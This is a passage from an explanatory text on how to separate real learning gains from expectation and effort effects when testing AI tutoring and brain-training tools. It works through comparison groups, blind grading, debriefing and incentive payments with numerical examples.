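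Researchers can also ask people how much they expect to improve on each outcome. Few brain training studies do this. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of 2016 to 2018 research with healthy older adults, found only four studies that had measured expectations. It is best to ask before people use the tool, because later answers will partly reflect how well it is working, and adjusting for them could remove some of the real benefit from the estimate. But asking in advance draws participants' attention to what the researchers are looking for. Boot and colleagues avoided this by asking a separate sample of people, who saw the activities and tests but did not do the training.

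These measurements are most useful if the study also tests a skill that people expect the tool to improve but that it doesn't teach. Suppose people think an AI writing coach will help their writing and their proofreading equally, though it teaches only writing. If the coached group gains 6 points more than the comparison group in writing and 1 point more in proofreading, expectations are unlikely to explain most of the 6-point difference. If it gains 6 points more in both, the coach's lessons probably didn't cause the extra gains.

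A comparison group that gets an equally credible alternative goes further. Say that average unaided scores are 62 after a month with an AI coach, 58 after a month with a well-designed program that people find just as promising, and 55 after a month on a waiting list:

coach and waiting list: 62 − 55 = 7

coach and credible alternative: 62 − 58 = 4

credible alternative and waiting list: 58 − 55 = 3

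The 4 points are unlikely to be due to expectations if the researchers have checked that people expected as much from the alternative. The 3 points are harder to interpret, because the alternative may have taught people something as well as raising their expectations. If it did, the coach adds more than 4 points compared with no help. A sham that teaches nothing would avoid this problem, but it would waste people's time and require deceiving them, which a school could hardly justify for a whole term.

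Blind grading keeps graders from favouring either group, but it doesn't control for participants' effort or confidence. It also helps if the people who run the sessions didn't build the tool, because few participants will tell a developer in person that his product taught them nothing, and a developer may encourage the AI group without meaning to. Having an outside firm write and score the tests, as in the Sierra Leone trial, keeps the developer's hopes from influencing the scoring, but students who use Gemini every week still know that someone is testing whether it works.

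Asking people afterwards what they thought the study was about can reveal who had guessed its purpose. Orne warned that the answers are unreliable, because participants know that admitting to a guess may spoil their results, and researchers don't want to lose the data. He called this a "pact of ignorance". None of the 28 students in the mouse experiment said they had suspected deception, even when asked directly, but politeness may partly explain their answers.

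Paying people for correct answers gives them all a reason to try, whatever they think the researchers want. It would probably have narrowed the gap between Hana's two scores by making her check her answers the first time. It helps less with Ivan, whose belief changes which questions he thinks he can solve. It also doesn't help with ratings such as "I feel more capable", which have no correct answer to pay for.

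Paying a randomly chosen half of each group would show how much effort matters. If the AI group leads by 6 points among unpaid people and by 1 point among paid ones, most of the lead among unpaid people came from the AI group trying harder. But as with Solomon's four groups, measuring the difference between the two leads takes about four times as many people as measuring the lead itself.
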